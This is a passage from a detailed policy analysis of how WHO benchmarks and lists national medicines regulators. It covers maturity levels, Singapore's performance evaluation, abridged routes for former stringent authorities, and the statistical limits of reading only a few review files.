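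A good argument for this strictness is that a country with excellent reviewers but no monitoring of side effects would be slow to find out that the reviewers had missed something. But the overall level is a poor guide to a regulator's reviews, because the regulator may be at level 2 only because of its laboratory. The levels of the individual functions are more informative, and WHO's official letter to a successful country states them alongside the overall level.

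### Who does the scoring

WHO benchmarks a country only at its request. The regulator's staff start by scoring every sub-indicator, explaining each score and uploading their evidence. They also draft a plan for closing the gaps. WHO, or an expert acting for it, then checks that this self-assessment is complete and that the evidence seems to support the scores. At this stage WHO and the regulator also agree which requirements do not apply.

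A team of WHO staff and regulators from other countries then carries out the formal benchmarking. The outside regulators must have completed training on the tool, and the country being assessed can ask WHO to replace any of them if it has a good reason. Nobody who helped the regulator prepare should take part. One assessor may be enough for each function, but WHO may assign two if the system is complex.

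WHO's model programme for a visit lasts five days and leaves about 20 hours for interviews and checking documents before the team begins to agree its findings on the fourth morning. An assessor responsible only for marketing authorisation would have a little over half an hour for each of its 35 requirements, and one responsible for the national regulatory system about 20 minutes for each of 60. Assessors should have read the evidence in advance, though the regulator may supply it as late as two weeks before the visit. This is enough time to confirm that a procedure exists and look at some examples of its use, but hardly enough to work through a dossier like Gilead's and judge whether the reviewers got it right.

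The team agrees on its scores, then discusses them with the regulator's staff, aiming for consensus. WHO concedes that some sub-indicators "may not be sensitive enough to provide an accurate benchmarking finding", which makes their scores easy to challenge. Assessors can adjust a score in response. If the two sides still disagree, the team explains why it is keeping the score, and the country can appeal.

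After the visit, the regulator has 20 working days to comment on the draft report. It can send new evidence, including evidence that it has since fixed a problem, which may change the result. In Tanzania, WHO required a number of adjustments during 2018 before the final assessment found that the country met the indicators for level 3. This flexibility makes sense in a tool for improving regulators, but the final level may be higher than the one the assessors would have given on the day they arrived.

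WHO regards the institutional development plan as the main product of benchmarking. For every requirement that is not fully in place, the plan recommends at least one action, with a deadline and somebody responsible. It also estimates the cost and suggests possible sources of funding. Most plans run for two to three years.

WHO repeats the benchmarking of systems it has recognised at level 3 or above, typically every three to seven years, whereas the "stringent" label had no such check. WHO may return earlier if the country changes its laws, reorganises the regulator or has an incident that calls the regulator's status into question.

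WHO publishes the names of successful authorities in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), but the detailed results belong to the country, and WHO shares them only with the country's consent. A regulator in Zambia deciding whether to trust another authority's reviews may therefore know that authority's maturity level but not which requirements it failed to meet.

WHO's statistics on maturity also include estimated levels. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues report that, for a global count in 2020, WHO estimated the levels of countries it had not yet benchmarked with the GBT. It used older assessments or, for some countries, their status as stringent regulatory authorities, which was based on ties to the ICH rather than on an assessment.

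### A scale borrowed from quality management

WHO adapted the four levels from ISO 9004, an international standard for helping organisations achieve lasting success. At level 1, an organisation has "no formal approach". At level 2, its approach is reactive, and it mostly responds to problems as they arise. At level 3, it has a stable formal system, and at level 4, it emphasises continual improvement. These phrases describe how people manage an organisation and would apply equally well to a hospital or a car factory.

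European medicines regulators had already been using the standard to assess one another. Their programme, the Benchmarking of European Medicines Agencies (BEMA), began in 2004, and the first visits took place in 2005. Each agency assesses itself, and then trained staff from other agencies visit, make their own assessment and write an anonymised report. The Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network behind the programme, stresses that this is not an audit for finding breaches of the rules and that nobody should use it to rank agencies.

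*The Benchmarking process of the European Medicines Agency Network inspires improvement*, published by the Finnish agency Fimea, describes the agency's fifth assessment, in 2023. Reviewers from the Polish, Hungarian and German authorities scored Fimea from 1 to 5 in areas such as strategy, crisis management and scientific decision-making. Its average score was 2.9 in 2006, 3.6 in 2013, 3.2 in 2017 and 4.2 in 2023. The organisers revise the questionnaire between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in scores comes from changes in the agency.

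In a scheme like this, an agency has little to lose by admitting a weakness. In its self-assessment, Fimea had already listed the manual work of tracking improvements to its quality system as a weakness before the visitors gave it a 3 for that area. WHO kept the self-assessment and the visits by fellow regulators but attached much larger consequences to the result. A country with vaccines to export, or a regulator that wants to be listed, has a strong reason to fix its problems but also a reason to play them down. WHO therefore depends more than the European scheme does on assessors who can spot what the regulator has left out.

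### How far the tool tests competence

The GBT's main limit, which WHO acknowledges, is that it requires staff to have the competencies for their jobs but generally neither defines those competencies nor assesses them directly. Assessors judge them mostly from what the authority produces. Regulators can use a separate WHO competency framework to look for gaps in their workforce and plan training.

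There are two exceptions, both optional additions to the formal visit. WHO can send assessors to watch a regulator's inspectors at work and judge their competence and attitudes. It can also make field visits to see how well side-effect monitoring works in practice. But WHO normally skips the observed inspection if the authority is an active member of PIC/S, the inspectors' association that featured in the Global Fund's original definition of a stringent regulator. WHO is again accepting membership in place of its own test, though PIC/S may well be a good judge of inspectors.

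WHO's manual describes no equivalent for the people who review dossiers. Reddy quotes several of the requirements for marketing authorisation. The authority should have guidelines on quality, laboratory and clinical data, and apply the same criteria to domestic and foreign products. It should involve outside experts when needed, set deadlines for its assessments and track whether it meets them. These requirements all concern procedure, and an authority with weak reviewers could meet them all.

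A high level for marketing authorisation also does not show which kinds of medicine an authority has experience reviewing. WHO's overview of this part of the tool notes that new medicines can require expertise that a regulator lacks, and that countries with limited resources may want to prioritise well-established products. An authority might review copies of old antibiotics very well but have seen few applications for new drugs.

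WHO invites regulators to report 56 figures about their work, including how many people assess products and how many applications arrived in the past year. These figures could show whether reviewers have more work than they can handle, but reporting them is optional and they do not affect the maturity level.

Level 4 adds only four requirements for marketing authorisation, and Reddy describes it as mainly about continuous improvement. Singapore's regulator, which in 2022 became the first to reach level 4 in a WHO assessment, still needed a separate evaluation of its performance before WHO could list it.

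## How does WHO check the quality of a regulator's reviews before listing it?

Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), reached the top maturity level in February 2022, and WHO listed it in October 2023. In between, WHO evaluated its performance. Assessors followed HSA's inspectors to a clinical trial, visited two hospitals and read the files behind a few of HSA's decisions. WHO skips all of these steps for regulators that already counted as stringent.

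### How the evaluation differs from benchmarking

A maturity level mostly reflects how well a country has set up its regulatory system. WHO's *Regulatory Updates* (2023) explains that the performance evaluation examines how well the system works in practice, and whether it does so consistently. For example, benchmarking checks that a regulator has deadlines for its reviews and tracks them, while the performance evaluation also checks whether it meets them.

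A regulator can apply once its country's system is at level 3 overall. On the standard route, it then has to pass four tests in each function for which it wants a listing:

- It must fully meet all the applicable GBT requirements at levels 1 to 3.
- It must fully meet the level 4 requirements that WHO has made mandatory.
- It must satisfy a set of performance indicators.
- It must pass the "performance evaluation tools", in which assessors observe inspections, make field visits or read files.

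WHO will not list a regulator that fails any one of these tests. The first test is stricter than level 3 itself. A regulator can be at level 3 with two marketing authorisation requirements incomplete, but it has to complete both before WHO will list it for that function.

To be listed for marketing authorisation, a regulator has to meet 31 requirements at levels 1 to 3 and three of the four at level 4 (Salvati, 2024, *Implementing the WHO-listed authority framework*). Three performance indicators also cover the advice it gives companies, whether it meets its deadlines and whether it publishes its decisions. According to WHO's *Performance Evaluation Summary Report* on the United Kingdom's regulator, a function can qualify as long as none of its performance indicators scores "not implemented", so a partial score seems to be enough. It is odd that WHO is stricter about a regulator's structure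 than about its performance.

WHO has experts read two or three of the regulator's assessments and judge them against 24 criteria, because none of the three indicators shows whether the reviews are good. Eleven criteria cover the quality of the report and four cover its completeness. Three cover scientific rigour, one each for the clinical data, the quality data, and the laboratory and animal studies. The other six cover how the regulator handled the application, the opinion it reached and how it followed up.

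The three criteria on rigour matter most to an authority considering whether to rely on a review. For lenacapavir, an expert would have to ask whether the reviewers had noticed the problem with the background rate of infection. If they had missed it, the EMA's report would not have mentioned it, and the expert could have discovered the omission only by going back to Gilead's data.

### What Singapore went through

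Toh, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe HSA's experience in *From benchmarking to global leadership*. They all work at HSA and are proud of the result, but they give unusually exact figures for what it took.

HSA wanted other countries to trust its decisions. It also hoped that faster approval abroad for products it had authorised would encourage companies to launch and make medicines in Singapore. In July 2019 the health ministry agreed that HSA should aim for level 4, and in October HSA volunteered as a pilot case for the new listing. WHO had never assessed HSA's regulation of medicines, so HSA had to start with a full benchmarking.

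WHO and HSA took about six months to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. About 50 HSA staff spent around 11,000 hours, over at least 11 months, preparing documents, refining procedures and answering WHO's questions. That is about six years of full-time work for one person. HSA gave WHO nearly 1,000 documents.

Because of the pandemic, the benchmarking took place online, over ten working days in October and November 2021. Seventeen assessors from other countries' regulators and six WHO representatives examined 251 sub-indicators, the same number as in Tanzania. They compared HSA's rules and procedures with records of its work, including some case files. They also discussed how many clinical trial applications should go to an advisory committee. HSA later set up a committee for the applications that most needed outside advice, such as those for first trials in people.

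The performance evaluation began eight months after WHO had announced the level 4 result. Eleven assessors took part.

| Date | What WHO examined | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 2022 | 35 level 4 indicators and 20 performance indicators, in seven functions | Online |
| 10–13 October 2022 | HSA's inspectors at work on a clinical trial inspection, with WHO's assessors shadowing them | On site |
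| 16–18 January 2023 | Monitoring of side effects, with visits to two public hospitals | On site |
| 6–10 March 2023 | Two marketing applications and two clinical trial applications | On site |
| January–April 2024 | Changes to market surveillance | Documents and an online meeting |

An assessor who shadows an inspector can see which problems the inspector notices and which questions the inspector fails to ask, neither of which appears in a written inspection procedure. Hospital staff can also tell an assessor whether, in practice, they report side effects and hear back from the regulator.

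WHO skipped observing an HSA factory inspection because HSA belongs to PIC/S, the inspectors' association. It also skipped the expert review of HSA's laboratory work because HSA is an associate member of a European network of official medicines laboratories. The network's European members audit one another against an international standard for testing laboratories, according to WHO's *Performance Evaluation Summary Report* on the EU's regulators. Membership of a body that examines its members' work is much better evidence of competence than a tie to the ICH was.

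During the consultations, HSA had asked WHO to recognise existing accreditations such as PIC/S. The PIC/S rule is open to other members too, so HSA got no special favour. But HSA also belonged to the working group that developed the criteria for inspections and licensing, so it helped write some of the criteria that WHO later used to assess it.

### The function that WHO held back

In October 2023 WHO listed HSA for six functions but not for the seventh, market surveillance. HSA regularly tested medicines from wholesalers but did not routinely sample them from retail pharmacies and similar outlets. It considered these outlets lower risk because it already licensed and inspected businesses along the supply chain.

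After the evaluation, HSA wrote a risk-based sampling plan into its procedures and began sampling medicines from these outlets every year. None of those medicines failed. WHO reviewed the changes and added market surveillance to the listing in May 2024.

HSA seems to have judged the risk correctly at the start, although it could hardly have been sure without taking the samples. The delay is also evidence that the performance evaluation is more than a formality, because the evaluation found a gap that had not kept HSA from maturity level 4, the highest. WHO gives a system the level of its weakest function, so HSA's market surveillance must already have been at level 4 when WHO announced the overall result.

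### Reading confidential files

The file review was harder to arrange because dossiers contain trade secrets, and the companies had to consent before WHO's experts could see them. HSA worried that the companies would refuse, so it asked WHO to send the experts to its offices instead of having the dossiers sent to WHO. The experts read the files on HSA's laptops, under confidentiality agreements, and could not copy or remove anything.

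This arrangement gave the experts direct access to the confidential material while protecting the companies. WHO concluded that HSA fully met the requirements for both kinds of application and that its work was at "an advanced level of performance". Regulators in other countries have to take this conclusion on trust, because outsiders cannot see the material the experts read.

### How much can two files show?

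Two marketing applications are a small sample. Suppose that a fifth of a regulator's reviews contain a serious flaw, such as overlooking a major weakness in a trial. If an expert picks two reviews at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both are sound and the regulator looks faultless.

If a share *p* of reviews is flawed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reviews are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance that the sample includes a flawed review, that figure must be 5% or less. If a fifth of reviews are flawed, the experts would need to read 14, because the figure is 5.5% for 13 reviews and 4.4% for 14.

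| Share of reviews with a serious flaw | Chance that two files are both sound | Files needed for a 95% chance of meeting a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 64% | 14 |
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 5% | 90% | 59 |

The same formula gives the highest rate of flaws still compatible with a clean result. If more than about 78% of a regulator's reviews were flawed, the chance of drawing two sound ones would be below 5%, the usual statistical threshold. Two sound files therefore rule out only flaw rates higher than that.

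The calculation relies on several assumptions, none of them quite true: that the experts choose at random from a large number of reviews, that they recognise every serious flaw, and that a flaw in one review doesn't make a flaw in another more likely.

The experts chose files from lists that HSA had supplied. If HSA had listed the reviews it was most confident about, rather than every recent application, the files would be better than average. The need for companies' consent could also have affected the choice, since a company whose medicine was approved easily has little reason to agree to have the review re-examined.

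Experts can also miss flaws, especially when they have four files to read in five days. If they recognised only half of the serious flaws, a regulator with flaws in a fifth of its reviews would look like one with flaws in a tenth. The regulator would pass 81% of the time, and the experts would need to read 29 files.

The last assumption makes the test look weaker than it is, because flaws often have a common cause. If a regulator had no competent statistician, its reviewers would probably make similar mistakes about almost every trial, and two files might be enough to expose them. Expert reading is therefore a reasonable way to detect a general weakness, but it doesn't work well for finding out how often a good regulator slips up. An authority choosing whom to rely on should probably worry more about general weakness, but if it relies on dozens of reviews, it will also run into occasional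 slips.

The files were also only part of the evidence. By March 2023, WHO's assessors had examined HSA's procedures, training records and earlier casework, which gave them good reason to expect sound reviews. The two files were consistent with that expectation. The two clinical trial applications added a little more evidence, although reviewing a proposed trial is a different task from judging a finished one.

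A larger sample, with 14 files of each kind, would have taken the experts seven working weeks at the pace of the Singapore visit. That is a lot to ask of visiting experts, who have their own jobs, but it is modest compared with the 11,000 hours that HSA spent on preparation.

### Shorter routes for established regulators

Most regulators on WHO's transitional list do not have to do everything Singapore did. WHO has three routes to listing, which differ in how much past evidence it accepts.

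| Route | Who can use it | GBT requirements | Observed inspections, field visits and file reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Regulators and regional systems that are not on the transitional list | All at levels 1 to 3 and the mandatory ones at level 4 | Yes |
| Streamlined | Those on the transitional list that WHO or its regional office for the Americas had already assessed | Those not yet assessed | Those not yet done |
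| Abridged | Stringent regulatory authorities | A selection | None |

All three routes include performance indicators. South Korea's regulator took the streamlined route. It applied in November 2021, and experts remotely reviewed its work on marketing applications and clinical trials between February and May 2023. WHO listed it that October, together with Singapore's regulator.

The abridged route, which WHO used for the EU's network of regulators, is very different. The network comprises the European Commission, the EMA and the national authorities of 30 countries, including Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and it applied as a single body in December 2022. It assessed itself, and WHO did a desk review of the results between February and April 2024, with online interviews on three days. WHO looked at 45 of the 268 GBT sub-indicators, and had classed 21 of those 45 as "for information only",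 but it checked all the performance indicators. Each of the 30 national authorities had to supply evidence on at least one indicator, so that WHO could test whether they all worked in the same way.

Nobody read a sample of the network's reviews for the evaluation. WHO considered this unnecessary because it already had other evidence, such as the medicines it had prequalified after European approval, membership of PIC/S and the network of official laboratories.

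This argument is fairly strong for the EMA. WHO's prequalification assessors regularly work from EMA reports, as they did with lenacapavir, and would probably have noticed if the reports were poor. But the evidence is partly circular, because WHO gave these medicines a shortened assessment on the grounds that it already regarded their regulators as stringent, so its assessors checked less closely for mistakes. A good record at the EMA is also weaker evidence of competence at a small national agency that leads few reviews.

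The United Kingdom's regulator took the same route in ten weeks in 2025, with a desk review and three online meetings. WHO praised its framework for defining the skills each role requires and evaluating staff against them. This is useful evidence that the regulator takes competence seriously, but no expert read the regulator's reviews during the evaluation to see what the framework achieves.

WHO (2025) is moving all the former stringent regulators to the new list through this kind of abbreviated evaluation. This keeps to the 2019 agreement that no regulator would transfer automatically. But the regulators whose reviews other countries use most can join the list without taking the one test that directly checks the quality of reviews.

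The practical case for this is that WHO has few experts to send, and checking a regulator with a long public record is less urgent than checking one that nobody has assessed. WHO could still have asked its experts to read two files from each regulator. At the pace of the Singapore visit, that would have taken a few days per regulator.

### Who makes the decision

WHO's staff present the results of each evaluation to an advisory group of senior experts on regulation, who serve unpaid for three-year terms and in a personal capacity. The group advises whether the findings support WHO's recommendation (WHO, 2022). Its members check whether WHO followed its own process and drew a reasonable conclusion, but they do not repeat the evaluation.

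Such a check is useful because, as one WHO official told Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, politicians and manufacturers push for their own countries' regulators to be listed. The group's members must declare their interests and may not take instructions from governments. The applicant's representatives can attend an open session, but the group agrees its advice in private.

The advisory group's independence has limits. WHO appoints its members, provides their papers, can end their appointments, decides whether to publish their reports and is free to ignore their advice. The timetable can also be tight. The last interview with the European network took place on 15 April 2024, and the group began its two-day meeting the next day. At the end of the meeting, it recommended listing all the network's authorities for every function.

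The group originally had 15 members. It now has 20 and also advises on whether a regulator has reached maturity level 3 or 4, according to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Regulatory Systems Strengthening (TAG-RSS)*.

### What a listing covers

WHO lists an authority for particular functions and types of product. The advisory group recommended listing the United Kingdom's regulator for six functions for medicines and seven for vaccines, but not for market surveillance of either. Another country could cite the listing as a reason to rely on the UK regulator's reviews of new drugs, but not on its sampling of drugs already on sale.

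Under WHO's policy, the public list should also state what evidence WHO reviewed and how it evaluated the regulator. This is a considerable improvement on the old label, and it lets a careful user find out which route a regulator took. The summary reports on the European and British regulators give the dates and methods and describe good practices at some length, but they give no scores for individual indicators and record no weaknesses. Someone choosing between two listed authorities would learn little from them about which has the better reviewers.

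WHO has also prepared a second edition of the policy, which extends listing to medical devices, including diagnostic tests, but it does not appear to have formally adopted this edition. In July 2026 it named 12 device regulators eligible for transitional status (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). It was still working on the full evaluation for devices, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices*.

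### How long a listing lasts

A first listing lasts five years unless WHO extends it. The listings of October 2023 come up for renewal in October 2028, and WHO has yet to show how demanding renewal will be. Its policy specifies only that the process will depend on risk.

After the first renewal, the listing has no expiry date. WHO monitors the authority continuously, focusing on the greatest risks. If a change or an event raises enough doubt that the authority still meets the requirements, WHO must re-evaluate it, but only on the points that caused concern. WHO can then remove the authority from the list after discussions with the authority and the advisory group, and must publish its reasons.

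Under these rules, a change as large as the one at the UK's regulator after Brexit could well trigger a re-evaluation.

A gradual decline would be harder to catch. A regulator might lose its best statisticians over several years while still following its procedures, meeting its deadlines and keeping its memberships. No single event would alert WHO, and the performance indicators for marketing authorisation might not change. Someone would have to read the reviews to notice, and the policy sets no date for doing that after the first renewal.

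## Who has been listed, and how far does the list differ from the old one?

By the end of 2025, WHO had listed 41 authorities from 39 countries. In 36 of those countries, the regulator already counted as stringent. The other three are South Korea, Singapore and Indonesia.

### How the list grew

WHO has announced new listings on four occasions:

| Announced | New on the list | Total authorities | Total countries |
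|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland | 3 | 3 |
| May 2024 | United States and the European network | 36 | 34 |
| August 2025 | Canada, Japan, United Kingdom | 39 | 37 |
| December 2025 | Australia, Indonesia | 41 | 39 |

The final row follows WHO (2025). The responsible department's annual report, WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), instead gives 38 member states, probably because Liechtenstein does not belong to WHO. The 22 December edition of the list (WHO, 2025) was still current in August 2026, so nothing seems to have been added in the first eight months of the year.

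WHO has listed 41 authorities on the basis of ten evaluations, three of which were of regulators from outside the old group. The 33 additions that WHO (2024) announced in May 2024 came from two evaluations, one of the FDA and one of the European network. The network accounts for 32 of these additions, with one joint entry for the European Commission and the EMA and 31 entries for national agencies, two of them German.

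Neither of the two newcomers of 2023 was listed for every function at first. Singapore's listing left out market surveillance. South Korea's first listing for medicines covered six functions (WHO, 2023) but left out marketing authorisation, the function that matters most to a country hoping to use Korean reviews of new drugs. In August 2025, WHO announced that the Korean listing covered every function (WHO, 2025).

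### One evaluation for 30 countries

WHO's policy lets a group of authorities apply as a single entity if they work under a common regulatory framework. The framework must at least ensure that the members have equivalent requirements, practices and quality assurance. The European network met this condition easily because its members apply the same EU medicines law and share the work of the EMA.

WHO evaluated the network as one system but gives each national agency its own entries on the list (WHO, 2025). The entries for the pharmaceutical services of Cyprus's health ministry and for France's national agency differ only in names and contact details. Both agencies are listed for seven functions for medicines and eight for vaccines. Both were first listed on 13 May 2024 and are due for renewal in June 2029. Their entries link to the same summary of the evaluation.

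A shared listing makes sense for a drug like lenacapavir, which the network's agencies assessed together. But national agencies also approve many medicines themselves, including most generics. A purchaser considering a generic that only Cyprus has approved would want to know about Cyprus's own reviewers, and the shared summary contains little about them.

It is also unclear what would happen if one agency in the network became much worse. WHO's policy provides for removing an authority or a regional system from the list, but has no rule for a weak member of an otherwise sound system.

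One complaint about the old label was that it gave Liechtenstein the same standing as the FDA. The two still have the same standing, because WHO listed both the FDA and the whole European network, which includes Liechtenstein, for every function for medicines and vaccines. Listing by function has so far produced few of the finer distinctions it was meant to allow. In December 2024, Salvati reported that 34 of the 36 listed authorities were listed for every function for both types of product, and another for every function for medicines. The United Kingdom is one of the few exceptions since then, because WHO's advisors did not recommend listing it for market surveillance.

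### Comparing the old group with the new

In 2009, 35 countries had stringent regulators. Croatia became the 36th when it joined the EU in 2013, and all 36 are now on the new list. WHO said it aimed to expand the pool of trusted regulators beyond this group, and so far it has added three countries.

The new list is almost as concentrated geographically as the old one. Of its 39 countries, 32 are European. The others are the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the three newcomers, which are all in Asia. The list still includes no country from Africa or Latin America.

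WHO describes Indonesia's regulator as the first from a middle-income country to be listed "as a standalone agency". WHO probably added the qualification because the European network it had already listed included Bulgaria, which the World Bank still classed as upper-middle-income at the time. Bulgaria has since moved into the high-income group, so the list now includes one middle-income country, Indonesia, and no low-income countries.

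None of the stringent regulators lost its standing in the change. They might all have been good, but the evaluation was also easy for them to pass. When the scheme began, WHO's director of regulation and prequalification, Rogério Gaspar, told Ravelo that for some of them it might be just a "light audit". WHO also had a practical reason to avoid failing them, because many purchasing rules depended on their approvals. Salvati includes disruption to procurement among the risks that worried people about the transition. The perfect pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the smaller regulators in the group are competent, because they have less of a public record to support that conclusion.

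Newcomers benefit in practice from being on the same list as the FDA. In October 2024, WHO's expert committee on pharmaceutical preparations decided that "stringent regulatory authority" would be read as "WHO-listed authority" in all existing WHO guidance once every stringent regulator had moved to the new list. Australia's was the last to move, in December 2025. Procedures that WHO wrote for medicines approved by stringent regulators, such as the shorter route to prequalification, should now also be open to medicines approved by South Korea's regulator.

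### Seventeen countries on the transitional list

WHO could not evaluate every regulator at once, so on 31 March 2022 it gave transitional status to regulators in 56 countries and to the EU. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* merges several older lists. Besides the stringent regulators, it includes regulators that had passed older WHO assessments for vaccines, reference authorities chosen by WHO's regional office for the Americas, and regulators that had reached maturity level 3 or 4 on the GBT.

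Of the 20 countries on the transitional list whose regulators were not classed as stringent, 17 are still waiting for a full listing:

| Basis for transitional status in 2022 | Countries still waiting |
|---|---|
| Reference authority for the Americas (some also had an older vaccine assessment) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico |
| Older WHO vaccine assessment only | China, Iran, Russia |
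| Maturity level 3 for vaccines | Egypt, India, Serbia, Thailand, Viet Nam |
| Maturity level 3 for medicines | Ghana, Nigeria, Tanzania |

Transitional status ends on 31 March 2027, and WHO does not appear to have moved the date. Most of these countries are unlikely to be listed by then. Singapore's regulator was listed four years after volunteering, even though it was unusually well prepared. WHO also has fewer people to do the work, because its department for regulation and prequalification lost 35 experienced staff in 2025. In the department's annual report, Gaspar calls this a considerable loss of knowledge and capacity.

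The order in which WHO evaluates regulators has also favoured the old group. Salvati explains that WHO ranks candidates partly by how much effort their evaluation will take, how ready they seem and whether others already recognise them as reference authorities. Established regulators do well on all three. This order is a sensible way to keep supplies flowing while purchasers change their rules, but it leaves the most difficult and informative evaluations until last.

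Listing is voluntary, so some countries may be in no hurry to seek it. Gaspar told Ravelo in 2022 that China was seeking level 3 for vaccines but had made a "political choice" not to seek it for medicines yet. He linked this choice to the fragmented way China's provinces regulate medicines.

WHO does not expect every authority on the transitional list to be fully listed. According to Salvati, the goal for 2027 is for each to be either listed or at maturity level 3 or 4. In late 2024, 22 of the original 57 authorities were still on the transitional list, and nine of those had already reached level 3 or 4. A vaccine manufacturer can apply for prequalification if its national regulator is at level 3, according to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*, so manufacturers in India or Viet Nam do not need their regulators to be fully listed. In 2022, Macé and colleagues suggested that purchasers of medicines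 consider gradually giving maturity levels some weight in their policies, with careful monitoring. This would reward regulators that have improved but are not yet listed.

### Medical devices start with another membership list

In July 2026 WHO published a transitional list for medical devices, which range from syringes and diagnostic tests to pacemakers. The list has 12 entries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and a European network of 30 countries.

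According to WHO (2026), these regulators came from two existing groups, and WHO did not evaluate them for the list. The first group was the regulators that WHO's prequalification programme already recognised for devices. The second was the members, as of 30 June 2026, of the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where regulators work to align their requirements. WHO had earlier set a similar cut-off date for qualifying ICH ties.

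WHO's reason, according to DevelopmentAid, is continuity. Countries already rely on other regulators' reviews of devices, and WHO has not finished designing the full evaluation. Until it does, an imperfect list may well be better than none, especially since WHO's prequalification staff have some experience of the regulators they recognise. But WHO also described the list as recognising authorities that had demonstrated their performance. Committee membership does not show how well an authority performs, and a small regulator deciding whom to rely on could easily take WHO's description literally.

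Brazil's regulator, which is on the list, described it more cautiously. Anvisa's *The World Health Organization publishes list containing regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026) calls the list a preparatory step and says that WHO and each regulator will define the exact scope of recognition later, during the performance evaluation.

The device list is more open than the medicines list in one respect, since it includes Brazil, China and Russia, none of which has a full listing for medicines. Inclusion depends on which countries the forum has admitted as members, and these are not always the countries listed for medicines.

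The transitional status for devices also has no fixed end date, because it lasts for five years from the day WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating device regulators. If that guidance came out in mid-2027, a regulator could keep its transitional status until mid-2032 without anyone having tested it.

### How many other countries could qualify?

Since level 3 is the entry requirement for medicines and vaccines, the number of countries at levels 3 and 4 gives a rough idea of who could come next. Sillo (2020), in *WHO Listed Authorities Framework*, gives WHO's count for November 2020:

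| Maturity level | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52% |
| 2 | 41 | 21% |
| 3 or 4 | 53 | 27% |

By April 2022 the number of countries at level 3 or 4 had risen to 56. In 2025 WHO gave rounded figures for the share of countries with weaker systems, two in three in one document and around 70% in another, which would leave roughly 58 to 65 countries at level 3 or 4.

These counts are partly estimates, and they make the pool of new candidates look larger than it is. If the 53 countries at level 3 or 4 in 2020 included all 36 with stringent regulators, only 17 others had reached those levels.

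Progress is easier to see in Africa, where WHO has confirmed the levels by benchmarking. Four African countries had reached level 3 by March 2022, up from one in 2018. WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026) names Mozambique as the tenth. The others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. All ten have met the main condition for applying, and WHO says more regulators have expressed interest but does not name them.

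So far, most of the regulators on the list were also on the old one, and WHO re-examined them fairly lightly. Three regulators have used the new route, but all three are in Asia and two are in rich countries. A better test of how open the route is will be whether regulators such as Ghana's or Brazil's are listed in the next few years. If they are, WHO's experts will normally have read some of their reviews, which they did not do for the agencies of the European network.

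## Does a listing show that a regulator's reviews can be trusted?

A listing is some evidence that a regulator's reviews are sound, but the assessors on WHO's own prequalification team do not treat it as enough, though they work in the same department as the staff who run the list. After WHO lists a regulator, they still want to read its full reports on at least five medicines before they consider relying on its approvals without seeing the reports.

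### How WHO's prequalification team uses the list

The team explains its rules in WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025). How closely it checks a medicine depends on who approved it:

| Who approved the medicine | Regulator's full reports | Company's full dossier |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten agencies with a long record in prequalification | Not required | Not normally required |
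| Another listed authority | Required for at least the first five products | Not normally required |
| An unlisted regulator at maturity level 3 or 4 | Required | Required |

When a listed authority has approved the medicine, the company sends WHO that authority's unredacted assessment and inspection reports. WHO's assessors check the reports against WHO's requirements, question the authority where necessary and aim to reach a first decision within 60 days. After five products, they consider whether they can stop reading the reports.

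WHO is piloting a fuller assessment for medicines approved by regulators at level 3 or 4. The team allows 120 days for a first decision and may rely on all of the regulator's work or only part, such as the review of the quality data. It also wants to find out how good the regulator's reports are and how far the regulator relies on others.

The ten exempt agencies are the EMA, the FDA, one of Germany's two regulators, and the regulators of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. WHO exempts them because it has prequalified many medicines based on their approvals over a long period.

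On 1 June 2025, the date of the guidance, three of the ten exempt regulators (Australia's, Canada's and the United Kingdom's) were not yet on the list. South Korea's and Singapore's regulators had been on it since 2023 but were not exempt. In the European network, 27 of the 31 national agencies were not exempt either. The prequalification team evidently gives more weight to its own experience with a regulator than to the listing.

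The team reads five sets of reports partly out of distrust, but also because it needs to learn how a regulator writes its reports and where to find things in them. Another reason is that two competent regulators may approve the same medicine to different specifications, while WHO wants every prequalified product to meet a common standard.

Five products are still a small sample. Even if all five reviews were sound, that would rule out only flaw rates above about 45%, by the same arithmetic used earlier for Singapore's two files. One advantage over Singapore's sample is that this one depends on which companies apply, not on a list the regulator drew up. But the assessors normally see the reports without the company's dossier, so they could easily miss a problem that the regulator's reviewers had also missed.

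Macé and colleagues argued in 2022, before WHO had listed any regulator, that buyers should trust listed authorities exactly as they trusted stringent ones. They reasoned that a listed authority would have passed an outside assessment, which no stringent regulator had to do. They have a point, since WHO's experts read some of South Korea's reviews before listing its regulator for that work. But the experts read none of Belgium's for the evaluation of the European network. Belgium's agency is exempt from that check because WHO has used its approvals for years.

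Macé and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach for regulators at level 3. Buyers would start with simple generic tablets that need no study in people to show that they match the original. If that went well, they would add generics that do need such a study, and then riskier products such as injections.

The Global Fund accepts approval by a listed authority, so it can pay for a medicine based on South Korea's approval before WHO's prequalification team has read any South Korean reports. A large buyer therefore relies on the listing more than WHO's own assessors do. WHO's policy leaves "ultimate responsibility and decision for use of the list" to those who use it.

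### What people involved in the scheme think of it

Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 14 organisations between September 2023 and April 2024. Six worked for WHO, ten for regulators that were on the list or had transitional status, six for United Nations agencies that buy medicines, and three for partner organisations, including the Gates Foundation. Only two came from regulators chosen because they rely on others. These were the regulators of Ghana and South Africa, and both had already reached level 3 for some products. Nobody came from a national regulator at level 1 or 2, although these regulators most need help deciding whom to trust.

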